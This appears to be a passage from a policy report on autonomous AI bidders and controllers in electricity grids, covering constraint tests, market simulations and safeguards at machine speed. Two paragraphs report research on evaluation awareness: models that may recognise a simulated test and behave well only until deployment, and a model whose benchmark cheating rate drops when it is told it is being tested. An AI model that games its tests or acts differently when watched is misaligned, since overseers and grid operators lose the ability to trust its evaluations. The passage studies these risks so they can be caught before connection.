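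In another *PowerZooJax* test, 12 batteries, solar plants and flexible loads share a local network. Each agent sees the voltage at its own location and a few neighbouring ones, plus a three-number summary of the whole network. The agents trained with a permitted voltage range of 94 to 106 per cent of normal, and the team then narrowed it to 96 to 104 per cent.

| Method | Power lost in the network | Half-hours per day outside the narrower range |
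|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2052 MW | 8.7 |
| Fixed rule based on local voltage | 0.2031 MW | 6.0 |
| Learning with a fixed penalty | 0.1974 MW | 4.9 |
| Learning with twice that penalty | 0.1974 MW | 4.9 |
| Learning with an adaptive penalty | 0.2051 MW | 7.9 |

Doubling the penalty made almost no difference, probably because the agents rarely incurred it. In the original range, voltages stayed within the limits even without any control. An agent can't learn from a penalty to avoid a limit it never reaches in training, so designers need to include rare and stressful conditions. The adaptive penalty did worse than the simple voltage rule on both measures.

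Other experiments show that how agents learn together affects how well they stay within limits. In *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (2026), controllers for small local grids train separately and then combine what they have learned. The standard way of combining it gave an average violation score of 9.77. A method that penalised violations cut this to 0.90 and earned a better reward, though the spread of the results suggests that two of the five training runs still broke limits. Central controllers with a view of the whole system had scores close to zero.

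*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) trains a separate critic for each type of limit, so an improvement in voltage can't offset an overloaded line. Of the methods tested on a 33-point network, this one had the fewest limit violations, at a competitive operating cost.

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) reports the strongest safety record, for a battery controller that met every limit in 500 test scenarios and took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. Its average performance gap was 5.2 per cent on one network and 2.0 per cent on another. But 500 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, which could mean almost two failures a day at one decision every five minutes. Even this controller would therefore need an independent limit at its connection.

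### Testing before connection

A bidding program that looks safe when tested alone may behave differently among others like it. Pan and colleagues simulated 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries that trade with each other. One household that charged its battery at midday and sold the power in the evening gained about €1.13 a day. As other households copied it, they raised the midday price and lowered the evening price, so the gain shrank and became a loss at around 210 to 240 households. Testing a single bidder against past prices would not have shown this effect.

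Such tests are now fast enough to repeat often. Each second, the software can simulate more than 27,000 steps of the household market, or about nine months of trading at 15-minute intervals, so a regulator could test a new payment rule on many populations of learning bidders before introducing it.

A rule can also pass because the test bidders miss a profitable strategy. In the local congestion market, all the programs kept their offers near the minimum price, although in some versions of the market a single company could have earned more by asking for about 3.2 times the minimum. The programs didn't find this offer because smaller increases lost them sales. A human trader or a more capable program could go straight to the higher price.

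*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids* (2026) checks whether any simulated bidder could still gain by changing its strategy once training ends. Prices and profits in its 39-point network settled after an initial fall, but stable prices alone don't show that bidders have run out of profitable strategies. Pan and colleagues also warn against reading their results as predictions of how real companies will behave.

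The *AI Reg Lab* (2026), run by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lets companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with an independent panel. The July session dealt with investment decisions, and participants concluded that AI should inform these decisions but people should remain accountable for them. The lab can expose gaps in a company's governance, but it doesn't run the software or authorise its use. Ofgem is also developing a technical sandbox, according to the UK government.

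Bidders built on large language models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. An old date, an unfamiliar company name or unusually tidy data could reveal that a market is simulated. A bidder that noticed might follow the rules only until it was connected to the real market.

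The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what you would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

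*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added a sentence telling models their task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment did not involve electricity trading.

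Testing on live data would remove many of the clues that a program is being tested. In shadow operation, which the UK government mentions as one way to introduce autonomous systems gradually, a program receives real market data but its decisions have no effect. This reveals technical faults and strange bids, but not how rivals or prices would react. The company could then give the program control of 5 MW and increase this in stages. But a program that controls 5 MW has little market power, so its good behaviour at that size is weak evidence of how it would behave with 500 MW.

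### Safeguards at machine speed

The UK government's September 2026 vision includes a deliberately extreme scenario in which the energy system largely runs itself. AI agents represent every generator, battery and flexible device and coordinate continuously. They might prevent a line from overloading, where today a person would order a wind farm to reduce its output. People set goals and limits and monitor the results. The government presents the scenario as a test of current arrangements, not as a forecast.

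Humans could not approve each action in this system. The government points out that a control room operator could be formally responsible for security but unable to scrutinise software that processes thousands of variables a second. At 0.21 milliseconds per decision, a program could make about 1.4 million decisions in the five minutes between dispatches.

A schedule produced by security-constrained dispatch may not stay safe if agents keep changing their plans after the operator issues it. The operator could instead give each agent a range, chosen so that every combination within the ranges respects the network limits. For example, if three eastern batteries share 15 MW of spare line capacity, each could draw up to 5 MW more at any time. This is less flexible, because one battery couldn't use another's unused share.

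Ramp limits at the grid connection would still work, because a device can enforce them without waiting for a message or a person. They are most dependable when built into equipment that the bidding software can't modify. Charges are less dependable at this speed, because if agents react faster than the operator updates its prices, they respond to outdated conditions. The market may then fail a stability condition that it met with slower devices.

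Tests before connection would become less useful with each software update. The government gives the example of a routine update that subtly shifts how batteries across a region operate, and says such changes challenge the practice of testing a system only once, before deployment. Companies could release each update to a small share of their devices first. For a program that supports 11 GW, as Fluence's does in Australia, a first release to 1 per cent of that capacity would limit the initial error to 110 MW. But a small first release would not reveal a problem that appears only when most devices run the new version.

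The government also wants credible ways to return to less autonomous operation, for example if a cloud provider that serves both the system operator and major generators fails. This becomes harder as people lose practice in running the system themselves. Switching to manual control could also cause the disturbance it is meant to prevent if every agent stopped at once. Operators could rehearse the switch during periods of low demand, one region at a time, accepting less efficient dispatch for a few hours to find out whether the simpler mode still works.
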